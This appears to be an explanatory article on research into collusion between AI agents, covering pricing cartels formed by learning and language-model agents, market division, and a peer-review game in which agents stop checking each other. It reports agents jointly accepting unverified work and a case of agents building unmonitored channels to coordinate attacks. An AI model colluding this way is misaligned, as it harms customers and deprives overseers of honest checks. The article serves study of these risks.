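# Can AI agents be designed not to collude? Research on collusion, bargaining and multi-agent testing

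## What collusion between AI agents is, and who studies how to prevent it

Collusion between AI agents is cooperation that their principals or a third party do not want, or that the rules of the setting forbid. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions over many steps, often with tools and memory, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. For example, two pricing agents might keep prices high at their customers' expense, or two agents might hide an error from the person who checks their work. Research on collusion is part of a field called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's problems, with the aim of helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Preventing collusion can conflict with that aim, because agents need much the same abilities to collude as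 to cooperate in ways people want.

### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two shops sell the same product and each leaves its pricing to an agent. Each agent picks a high or low price without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative and stand for the benefit to each party.

| Prices | Seller A | Seller B | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
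| A low, B high | 7 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| A high, B low | 1 | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Both low | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 |

We first consider only the sellers. If B prices high, A earns 7 by pricing low and 6 by pricing high. If B prices low, A earns 4 by pricing low and 1 by pricing high. A does better by pricing low either way, and so does B, so both price low and earn 4 each when they could have earned 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet all do worse if none cooperates than if all do.

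In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) gives a formal and slightly wider test. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (here 6 against 4), cooperating alone (6 against 1), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (12 over two rounds against 7 + 1 = 8). There must also be some greed, a gain from undercutting a cooperator, or some fear, a loss from cooperating when the other defects. The sellers have both, with greed worth 7 − 6 = 1 and fear worth 4 − 1 = 3, so prices in this market fall mainly because each seller worries about being the only expensive shop.

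The only Nash equilibrium is also for both sellers to charge the low price, meaning that neither can gain by changing its price alone. A seller that raises its price alone sees its payoff fall from 4 to 1. Both charging the high price is not an equilibrium, because either seller can increase its payoff from 6 to 7 by cutting its price. If the shops opened for only one day, customers would not need to worry about collusion.

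Shops open every day, though, and that changes the result. In a repeated game, the parties play the same game many times, so an agent can reward or punish another's earlier choices. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest such strategy, the "grim trigger", which is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Let the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If both sellers follow the grim trigger and keep to the high price, each gets 6 + 6γ + 6γ² + … = 6/(1 − γ). A seller who undercuts gets 7 once and then 4 in every later round, for a total of 7 + 4γ/(1 − γ). Keeping to the high price is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more, so neither seller gains by undercutting, and both charging the high price is an equilibrium.

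The two shops have not exchanged any messages. Tacit collusion is collusion that agents reach by watching and matching each other's moves, without an agreement in words. It doesn't require clever planning. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on E-Commerce Platforms*, Mibuari and colleagues describe the worry that pricing algorithms will arrive at collusive prices "through nothing more than profit feedback". Experiments with learning pricing agents have produced such prices.

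Repetition makes collusion possible, but doesn't guarantee it. If both sellers set low prices every day forever, that is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many patterns between that and full collusion. The results describing this range of equilibria are known as the folk theorem. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider the range a serious problem for anyone who wants agents to cooperate, because two agents may aim for different equilibria and fail to reach any. They also cite a model of players on a social network in which a gradual change in the parameters switches the group from full cooperation to none. They call repetition a rather brittle basis for cooperation. That brittleness could be welcome to a competition authority, since collusion is a form of cooperation.

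The high price is collusion, and not simply cooperation, because of the fourth column. When the sellers cooperate, their joint takings rise from 8 to 12, but the customers' payoff falls from 10 to 2 and the total falls from 18 to 14. One can't see this harm from the sellers' payoffs alone. The same payoffs could belong to two fishing fleets that share a lake, with "high price" replaced by "small catch". The third party is then whoever will want to fish there in ten years, and they gain when the fleets hold back. A designer would want agents to cooperate at the lake and compete in the shops, although their incentives are identical in both places. To identify collusion, one therefore has to look beyond the colluders and say whose interests count.

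### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether cooperation is desirable and whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed. If cooperation is desirable but the agents fail to achieve it, the failure is called miscoordination when they share an objective and conflict when their objectives differ. If the agents cooperate when cooperation is undesirable, the failure is called collusion.

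Miscoordination can occur even when agents are competent and share a goal. Hammond and colleagues showed this by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One learned the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The untrained models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The experimenters chose conventions that would clash, and the model is an old one, so these results don't indicate how often such failures happen in practice.

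Hammond and colleagues define conflict more broadly than everyday usage does. They mean any outcome, among parties with mixed motives, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, which means that some other outcome would help at least one party and hurt none. Overfishing and war both count. In the two-seller table, whether an outcome is a conflict depends on which parties are counted. If only the sellers are counted, both pricing low is a conflict, because 6 each is better than 4 each. If the customers are counted too, it is not a conflict, because any change that raises profits hurts them. In fact, none of the four outcomes is then a conflict, since every move that helps one party hurts another. A researcher who models only the sellers will therefore report a cooperation failure and may try to fix it.

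Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, because the outcome people want goes against the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may make these problems worse.

### Three definitions of collusion

The oldest notion of collusion comes from economics, where it means that firms that ought to compete stop competing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists the standard cases as fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up a market, all at consumers' expense. Such conduct is typically illegal and usually secret. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, which the grim trigger illustrates.

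In 2023 Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a general formal definition for learning agents that does not refer to markets. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate it in terms of gains and losses. A coalition colludes if, compared with a baseline set of strategies π, an alternative set π′ gives each of its members a higher payoff and those outside it a lower one. The members' intentions do not matter. A stronger version also requires a Nash equilibrium, so that the arrangement can hold without outside enforcement. If the baseline is both shops charging low prices, and customers count as a party, then both charging high prices is collusion in the basic sense even if the shops open for only one day. It meets the stronger requirement only if the game repeats and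 γ is at least 1/3.

Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists and define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They give several reasons for going beyond the economists' definition. It is hard to ascribe an intention to collude to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what such algorithms do. The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may also fail, because two agents can act in concert through a common origin, such as shared training, without exchanging anything that looks like a message. Agents may also cooperate harmfully even if they were never rivals.

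That last case matters most for AI safety, since several proposed safety methods set one AI system to check or argue against another and lose their effectiveness if the two cooperate. It is also no longer only theoretical. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) refers to a 2026 incident in which agents confined to test environments built unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on a third party. *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing framework by Nakamura and colleagues, deals with a less conspicuous form of collusion, in which agents working on a shared task collude to pursue a secondary objective. None of these agents is a competitor suppressing competition, so the economists' definition doesn't cover them.

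Applied to four cases, the definitions come apart like this:

| Case | Gains and losses | Unwanted cooperation | Economists' sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers agree in messages to price high | Yes, if customers count as a party | Yes | Yes, explicit |
| Two sellers arrive at high prices by trial and error | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes, tacit, though the law may not reach it |
| Two agents on one team hide an error from their checker | Only if the checker has a payoff in the model | Yes | No |
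| Two delivery firms' agents share vans and take trade from a third firm | Yes | Not unless someone has grounds to object | No, if customers pay no more |

The example of the shared vans shows the weakness of identifying collusion by counting gains and losses. Ordinary business success also leaves insiders better off and a rival worse off, so the formula would count it as collusion. The formula can also miss real collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz's version requires outsiders to lose, but a third shop that stays out of the cartel may profit from its neighbours' high prices. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. If prices were already high when measurement began, keeping them high produces no gain over the baseline and so does not count as collusion.

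Rose and colleagues make the more practical objection that the definition assumes exact knowledge of each agent's utility. That assumption nearly holds for a pricing algorithm built to maximise profit. But when a principal asks a language-model agent in plain English to "get a good deal", the instruction doesn't define a numerical utility, so the experimenter has to supply one.

Defining collusion as "unwanted cooperation" avoids these problems by leaving them to judgement. The definition covers every case people worry about but gives no test for any of them. A designer who must write a rule, or a regulator who must show a breach, will eventually have to work out the gains and losses, and justify whose count and what baseline they are compared with. The broad definition is still more useful for describing the range of the problem.

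### What the research agendas ask

Dafoe and colleagues identify four capabilities that agents need to cooperate: understanding other agents' beliefs, incentives and abilities; communicating with them despite mistrust; making commitments that others can rely on; and building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems. In one of their examples, a car that needs to cross several busy lanes depends on another car to make room, which it will do only if the first car can commit to moving on rather than staying in the other car's lane. The same capabilities would help the two shops run a cartel. Each seller would want to predict how its rival will respond to a price cut, communicate with that rival, make promises the rival believes, and belong to a trade association that punishes cheats.

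Clifton's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, starts instead with failures of bargaining. Clifton is concerned about conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, reasoning that the losses from a failed bargain grow with the power of the parties. Fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, and Clifton takes three standard explanations of why rational parties might still fight from the political scientist James Fearon: they cannot commit to a peaceful settlement, each has private information about its strength and a reason to misstate it, or the thing in dispute cannot be divided. Clifton gives little weight to the third explanation, because two countries that trust the same war simulator could award the whole territory by a simulated draw, weighted by each side's chance of winning,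 and both would avoid the losses of a real war.

The remaining two, commitment and information, can both do harm. In the game of Chicken, the driver who first throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it and has not just done the same. Clifton fears that AI systems might race to make threats binding in this way. Being able to inspect one another could help, because each side would notice dangerous commitments early. It could also make such commitments more attractive, because they give little advantage unless the other side can see them. These are bargains whose failure harms the parties themselves. The Center now lists its current research priorities on another page, so the agenda is best read as its thinking in 2020.

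Conitzer and Oesterheld ask how game theory must change for players that others can copy, simulate and read. They first show why it isn't enough for each agent to have good intentions. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Humanity wants that lower quality to be as high as possible. The agents nearly share this goal, since each scores the lower quality, but whichever agent chose it also gets a bonus of 4, split evenly in a tie. If both choose 7, each scores 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 scores 10. From 6 and 6, an agent gains by dropping to 5, and this continues until both choose 0 and score 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. The agents undercut each other as competing shops do, but here the undercutting harms the public instead of helping it.

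Software agents can achieve cooperation in ways that people cannot. Two principals could each submit a program that cooperates only if the opposing program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise defects. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, though a fragile one. An agent that knows others can simulate it may also behave well because it cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld apply this idea to a market in which a financial regulator places copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange, where a forbidden strategy is easier to spot, and fines them in real dollars for using it. An agent that cannot rule out being in the simulation may conclude that the strategy is unprofitable. They note that most of their questions also apply to preventing cooperation, but the rest of the article is about achieving it.

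Hammond and colleagues took up the reverse question in earnest. Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a funder of research in the field, has more than forty authors, Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld among them, and it asks by what mechanisms groups of agents go wrong. Beside the three kinds of failure they set seven risk factors, most of which can feed any of the three:

- information asymmetries, where agents know different things and may deceive;
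- network effects, where a small change in who is connected to whom alters the behaviour of the whole;
- selection pressures, where training or user choice favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to each other produce feedback loops;
- commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises, or can make credible threats;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has;
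- multi-agent security, where groups of agents open new routes of attack.

Selection pressure is perhaps the least obvious of these, but it is the easiest to see in the example of the two shops. An owner who tries several pricing agents and keeps the most profitable one will tend to keep the one that has learned to hold the price at 6, even if the owner means no harm.

### Where the money goes

Funders have followed the shift from single agents with shared goals to populations of agents with different owners. In its *Research Grants 2025* call, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating the capabilities and inclinations of agents that affect cooperation. It considers failures between agents with different objectives the most important, and it generally excludes work on aligning one agent with one person. Its grants up to then were on the scale of academic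 research, ranging from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000.

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a larger sum, up to $10 million, jointly with the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. The money is for realistic test environments, research on how networks of agents behave, protocols for agents to establish identity, reputation and commitments, and ways to monitor and control agents already in use. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants had until 8 August to request either up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million, with decisions due in autumn 2026. For-profit companies cannot lead a project, and reviewers consider whether commercial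 interests alone would fail to solve the problem.

### Whether better cooperators make better colluders

Much of this research, if it succeeds, will produce agents that understand, signal and commit better than today's. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation helps those inside a group but may harm those outside it. Their examples include criminals who rely on cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems, peer reviewers who solicit payment from authors, and firms that set prices together. Many cooperative skills are also useful for coercion, since the ability to make credible promises also lets an agent make credible threats. Cooperation and coercion are hard to separate in training because groups often sustain cooperation by punishing defectors.

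They hypothesize in reply that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to improve welfare on the whole. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, they argue, and harm to outsiders is a second-order effect that these benefits should often outweigh. They also argue that gains in cooperative skill add up when everyone makes them, whereas gains in coercive skill cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons. Finally, they point to history, where larger and more inclusive groups, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

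The two-seller market is an awkward case for this reply. The "second-order" loss to customers there is 8, twice the sellers' gain of 4. The cancelling argument applies to coercion but not to collusion, because when both sellers become better at cooperating, their skills add up and make a cartel easier to form. That leaves the condition that the gains be widely shared. If customers had capable agents too, those agents might organise and refuse to buy at the high price. But this would be harder for them than colluding is for the sellers, because there may be thousands of customers to persuade, while each seller has to persuade only the other. Dafoe and colleagues describe the conditions under which the hypothesis holds as an important open question.

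They also suggest, more modestly, favouring abilities that help mutually beneficial cooperation more than they help its abuses. Their candidates include messages that a listener is free to ignore, trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify what an agent has observed, and contracts that bind several parties instead of unilateral commitments. The list makes sense as protection against threats, but much of it does not help prevent collusion, and some of it makes collusion easier. Two sellers who both want to collude can coordinate through messages they are free to ignore, and a binding contract between them can stabilise a cartel. An ability that favoured cooperation over collusion would have to work less well when the people harmed by a deal are left out of it, for instance because an agreement takes effect only if those people, or someone acting for them, can read it and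 object.

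## How pricing agents come to keep prices high

Two sellers who compete every day can keep prices high if each expects to lose more later from cutting its price than it would gain today. In the two-seller market described earlier, this requires a discount factor γ of at least 1/3 when a rival responds to a cut by charging the low price forever.

The same reasoning works for any market. Let D be a seller's profit in the round when it undercuts, C its profit from colluding and N its profit once everyone competes. A seller that undercuts gains D − C once and loses C − N in every later round, so the high price can last if γ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), which for the two shops is (7 − 6)/(7 − 4) = 1/3. The threat is credible because, once both sellers charge the low price, neither gains by raising its price alone. If the threat works, neither seller has to carry it out, so an outside observer sees only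 steady high prices.

The condition is harder to meet with more sellers. Suppose n sellers offer the same good and customers buy from the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they split a total profit M and each earns M/n. A seller who undercuts the others by a penny takes nearly all of M, but the competition that follows drives profits to zero. The condition becomes γ ≥ (M − M/n)/M = 1 − 1/n, so the threshold is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. The threshold in the two-seller table is below 1/2 because a shop that is undercut there keeps some of its customers.

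The other sellers also have to notice the price cut. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the condition when a rival detects undercutting only with probability ρ: γ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). In the two-seller table, γ must be at least 1/(1 + 2ρ). That minimum is the familiar 1/3 if the rival always notices, 1/2 if it notices half the time, and 1, which no seller can reach, if it never notices.

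Software can easily be patient enough. Most of the experiments below set γ at 0.95, which meets the 1 − 1/n condition for up to twenty sellers. But meeting this condition only means that high prices can last once the sellers have adopted matching threats. It doesn't explain how agents that start with no knowledge of the market and cannot communicate with each other would come to adopt them.

### Q-learning and the forced price cut

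Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello took up that problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the simulation study from which most later work descends. Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a situation, here the two prices charged in the last round, and each column for a price the agent could charge next. With 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 rows. Each entry estimates the discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the agent replaces the entry it used with

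0.85 × (old entry) + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best entry in the new row).

The agent usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks one at random. These random picks become rarer until they stop. The agent has no model of its rival and no instruction about cooperation.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit-gain index, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture. It is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. In the two-seller table, an average profit of 5.7 would score (5.7 − 4)/(6 − 4) = 0.85. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which repeated and analyzed the experiment, reports that the simulated pairs also scored about 0.85.

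High profits could have many causes, so Calvano and colleagues added a test. They let two agents' prices settle, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices rose back to their old level. They interpreted this as a learned scheme of punishment and reward. This interpretation made the study influential in competition policy because it made the agents look like a cartel that disciplines its members.

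### Learned punishment or a failure to learn competition

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents and found the same pattern. When they forced one agent to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and both agents returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006. They then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a cartel should welcome, but the rival cut its price in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already reported such price wars after price rises.

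The return to high prices is also weak evidence. Once learning stops, the two agents' tables determine each pair of prices from the previous pair, so play must eventually repeat. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 possible price combinations lead to the same final prices or cycle, so these agents would return there after any disturbance, whatever its cause. Even pairs of agents with random numbers in their tables returned in 70% of trials, though more slowly.

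None of this rules out punishment, since a seller who punishes briefly and then forgives would also return to the high price from any starting point. But the forced price cut can't establish punishment by itself. A more direct test is whether any departure from the high price is profitable, because the threat of punishment sustains that price only if none is. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree with the original study about a one-round cut followed by a return to normal, finding that it loses money in 92% of pairs. But they also calculated the best possible plan against each partner's fixed table, which raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The agents missed these plans because their random experiments faded out before they found them.

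Calvano and colleagues have a reasonable reply. In about half of their sessions, the agents reached an equilibrium along the path they followed, and the average gain missed on that path was only 0.2%. Their test checks whether an agent could do better by changing a single step, while the 17.5% gain comes from a whole plan that may keep departing from the path. A seller would need its rival's complete table to find that plan, which no real seller has. The available gain also fell to 10.4% when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs of agents under the original, stricter stopping rule.

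*Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses the established terms "genuine" collusion, in which rewards and punishments keep prices high, and "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms merely fail to find profitable price cuts. Other experiments suggest that spurious collusion is common. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from algorithms that could not punish. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted agents competed normally once they also learned from what other prices would have earned. The original pairs seem to show a mixture of the two, since their responses deter the simplest price cut but they largely fail to find profitable strategies beyond it. Customers pay the same in either case, but spurious collusion is more vulnerable to a rival that keeps experimenting.

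Collusion between pricing agents is also slow to form, and it weakens when the agents meet new rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for 2 million rounds, which would take more than 200 years for a shop that changes its price every hour. A firm could train its agent in simulation instead, but the agent would then meet a rival it had never played. They tested this by pairing agents from separate runs with learning switched off. The average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on an index where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. Calvano and colleagues had made the same swap with learning left on. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of further rounds, which is more than a year of hourly price changes.

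Agents also collude less when they have more prices to choose from. With 200 possible prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites evidence that companies use Q-learning in their pricing systems, so the risk is real. But two independently trained Q-learners probably won't collude immediately when they first meet in a market.

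### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no such training because the text it learned from already included a great deal about markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents were given their costs but were not told how demand responded to price or that their competitor was a computer. They could not exchange messages.

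Fish and colleagues told every agent to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", then varied a few further lines of the instructions. In the first version, P1, they repeated this aim and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, P2, they allowed risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

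Over 21 runs each, both versions produced prices above the competitive level, which is about 1.47 in this market when the product costs 1 to supply. P1 led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of about 1.93, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. When asked, P1 agents also answered that a lower price usually sells more, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

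Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and P1 agents had written 60% of them. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound the runs to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let play continue. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence of a mechanism than anything in the Q-learning studies, because the researchers changed the agents' reasoning and prices changed as a result. The researchers also found that agents responded to low prices with low prices and to high prices with high prices over several rounds, more strongly under P1. That finding comes from ordinary play, so it can't show whether an agent that kept undercutting would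 have profited.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the result for GPT-4, now an old model, also holds for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. It still holds with random noise, unequal demand, firms that use different pricing algorithms, and instructions to discount the future.

### Adding sellers and making them unequal

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between agents would break this pattern of high prices. They ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in the same kind of market, ten times for each condition. Two patient agents, told to use a discount factor of 0.95, settled at 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about the current round settled at the competitive price of 1.47. When a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, prices ended about 10% above the competitive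 level. When only one seller could see the other's past prices, they ended 7% above it. The last two results fit the direction of the theory, although strictly, a seller that cares only about the current round should never collude.

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one slowed convergence but changed little else. Prices still settled 21% above the competitive level, after 458 rounds instead of 195. The larger model held a fairly steady price and the smaller one gradually moved towards it. The difference in ability between these two models therefore did not protect customers from high prices.

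The number of sellers mattered more, but the published percentages need some care. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. On that measure three sellers were 36% too expensive, four 11% and five only 3%. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, however, and the monopoly price rises because more varieties are on offer. Solving their demand formula for each number of sellers gives these benchmarks:

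| Sellers | Competitive price | Price the agents reached | Monopoly price | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 (lowest seller) | 2.10 | not within 1,000 |

Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, although agents might also pick that price because it is a round number. With five sellers, prices never settled, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed, but even the lowest of the five prices was about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers. Adding sellers therefore helped customers a good deal without bringing full competition. Impatience can't explain why larger groups had more trouble colluding, since five sellers of an identical good would need a γ of only 4/5 to sustain collusion. They seem to have had more difficulty agreeing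 on a price without talking.

In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, unequal patience and unequal data again lowered prices. Two patient copies settled at 2.31, well above the monopoly price, which reduced their profit. Two short-sighted copies went down to 1.05, just above cost, although each could have earned more by charging more. A seller that calculated its best price would do neither, so these agents probably treated the instruction about patience as a cue to be friendly or aggressive. That would also explain why telling patient copies to avoid collusion lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04. A firm that profits from the high price has little reason to tell its agents to avoid collusion.

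### Dividing markets and agreeing price floors

Sellers can also collude by dividing up markets, without agreeing on prices. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms can each make two products, production is free, and each product's price is 12 minus the total quantity of that product. If both firms compete in both markets, each makes 4 units of each product, the prices are 4, and each firm earns 16 + 16 = 32. If each firm makes only one product and leaves the other to its rival, it makes 6 units, sells them at 6 each and earns 36, and customers pay 50% more per unit.

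In a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which *Institutional AI* (2026) takes as its starting point, profit-seeking language-model agents with lasting memory divided several products between themselves without communicating. An investigator looking only for matching prices would miss this, because the firms no longer sell the same products after the split.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each sought its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent argued in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margin. When the experimenters removed all direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

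Price-matching by itself doesn't prove collusion. Identical shops that compete hard also end up at the same price, which here would be close to 10, so the margin they keep is the better evidence. The listings board makes detection easy because every seller can see a price cut immediately, so ρ is effectively 1. Anthropic attributes part of the effect to how similarly agents built on the same model behave. Similarity can also hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents adopted the same strategy, defected at the same moment and ruined their joint score.

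### Instructions, starting prices and real markets

None of these experimenters told the agents to collude, but all of them gave the agents profit as a goal. For language models, the phrase "in the long run" also matters because it encourages the patience that collusion in a repeated game requires. In Keppo and colleagues' comparison, the same model's price rose from 1.47 to 1.80 when its stated discount factor went from 0 to 0.95. A shop owner who writes an ordinary instruction about long-term profit is therefore asking for something that collusion provides. Outside pricing, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise from a bluffing game in which agents could accept secret tools for collusion. Eight open-weight models accepted as often as before, while GPT-4.1's acceptance of a secret strategic hint fell from 100% to 14%. This suggests that the goal explains some of the behaviour,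 but how much it explains differs by model.

To show that agents have raised prices together, researchers need to know what the agents would charge if they weren't colluding. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) set out to test whether collusion survives when a new agent replaces one of the colluders. The first pilot used Fish and colleagues' market with the P1 instructions and a more recent model, GPT-6-Luna. Prices settled into a collusive range in three of five markets and stayed above the monopoly price in the other two. Replacing one seller in each of the three colluding markets broke the pattern, but only because the newcomer opened near the price ceiling mentioned in its instructions, above the cartel's price. A second pilot, an auction with five sellers who could chat, failed for a related reason. Each seller had only one lot to sell per hour, so none could gain by undercutting,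 and even sellers whose memory had been wiped copied the last public price. Cahyono judged both markets unusable because fresh agents had no competitive default to return to.

If new agents begin far above the monopoly price, the high prices after 300 rounds in the earlier results may partly reflect agents that were still lowering their prices. Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted agents did reach the competitive price, and the planted-sentence experiment moved prices from a common starting point, which partly eases this concern. Anyone repeating these studies should still run agents with no reason to collude in the same market and report their final prices.

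Sellers in real markets use different software, which may make high prices harder to sustain. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent kept prices within 2% to 8% of the competitive level, without any lasting agreement. But firms may also buy the same model from the same supplier, which may make high prices easier to sustain. Fish and colleagues note that several firms, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. The closest field evidence concerns older algorithms. According to Keppo and colleagues, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that algorithmic pricing raised margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This is consistent with algorithms learning to keep prices high together, but we cannot tell from the stations' price records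 whether they did so by punishing undercutters or by ceasing to try undercutting, because either would produce steady high prices.

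## How agents that check each other's work come to stop checking

Companies that run many AI agents can have one agent review another's work, since people don't have time to read all of it. The arrangement fails if the agents approve each other's work without checking it. Unlike the pricing agents, these agents aren't rivals, and they have no profit margin from which an outsider could infer what happened. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang tested whether two agents keep checking each other's work when they work together for a long time.

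### The peer-verification game

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function meets its specification or answering a question from a database. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete, unsummarised log of tool calls.

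*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) allows five rounds of messages of at most 200 characters each, or about 1,000 characters in all. The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, so they are too long to send, and the only verdict the rule allows is to reject. Afterwards each agent sees its reward, learns whether the verdicts were right, and writes a private note that it keeps for later episodes.

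An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept. According to Luo and colleagues, this never happened in the first episode but happened at least once in 93.6% of the ten-episode runs across ten models. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes and that joint acceptance became the norm in 79% of runs.

Rates of joint acceptance differed widely between models. Luo and colleagues rescored the published transcripts for ten of the fifty task sequences and found joint acceptance in 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, 49% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a closed model. With only ten runs per model, small differences between models mean little. Ability at the tasks did not prevent joint acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and its agents jointly accepted in 82% of episodes.

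### What the reward favours

An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on the agent's work is correct. It controls only the first 10. Suppose the partner's work is right with probability p, and the agent has no log to check it against. Accepting then earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2. Luo and colleagues put p at 0.87 for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model they ran in the same game, so accepting would earn 8.7 points on average, compared with 1.3 for rejecting.

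The difference between the two, 10(2p − 1), grows as the partner gets better at its work. It is 0 when p is 1/2, 7.4 at 0.87 and 9.8 at 0.99. So better agents are under more pressure to stop checking each other.

This incentive is simpler than the one that kept prices high in the two shops, because an agent earns more for its own verdict by accepting, whatever its partner does. Neither agent needs to be patient or threaten the other.

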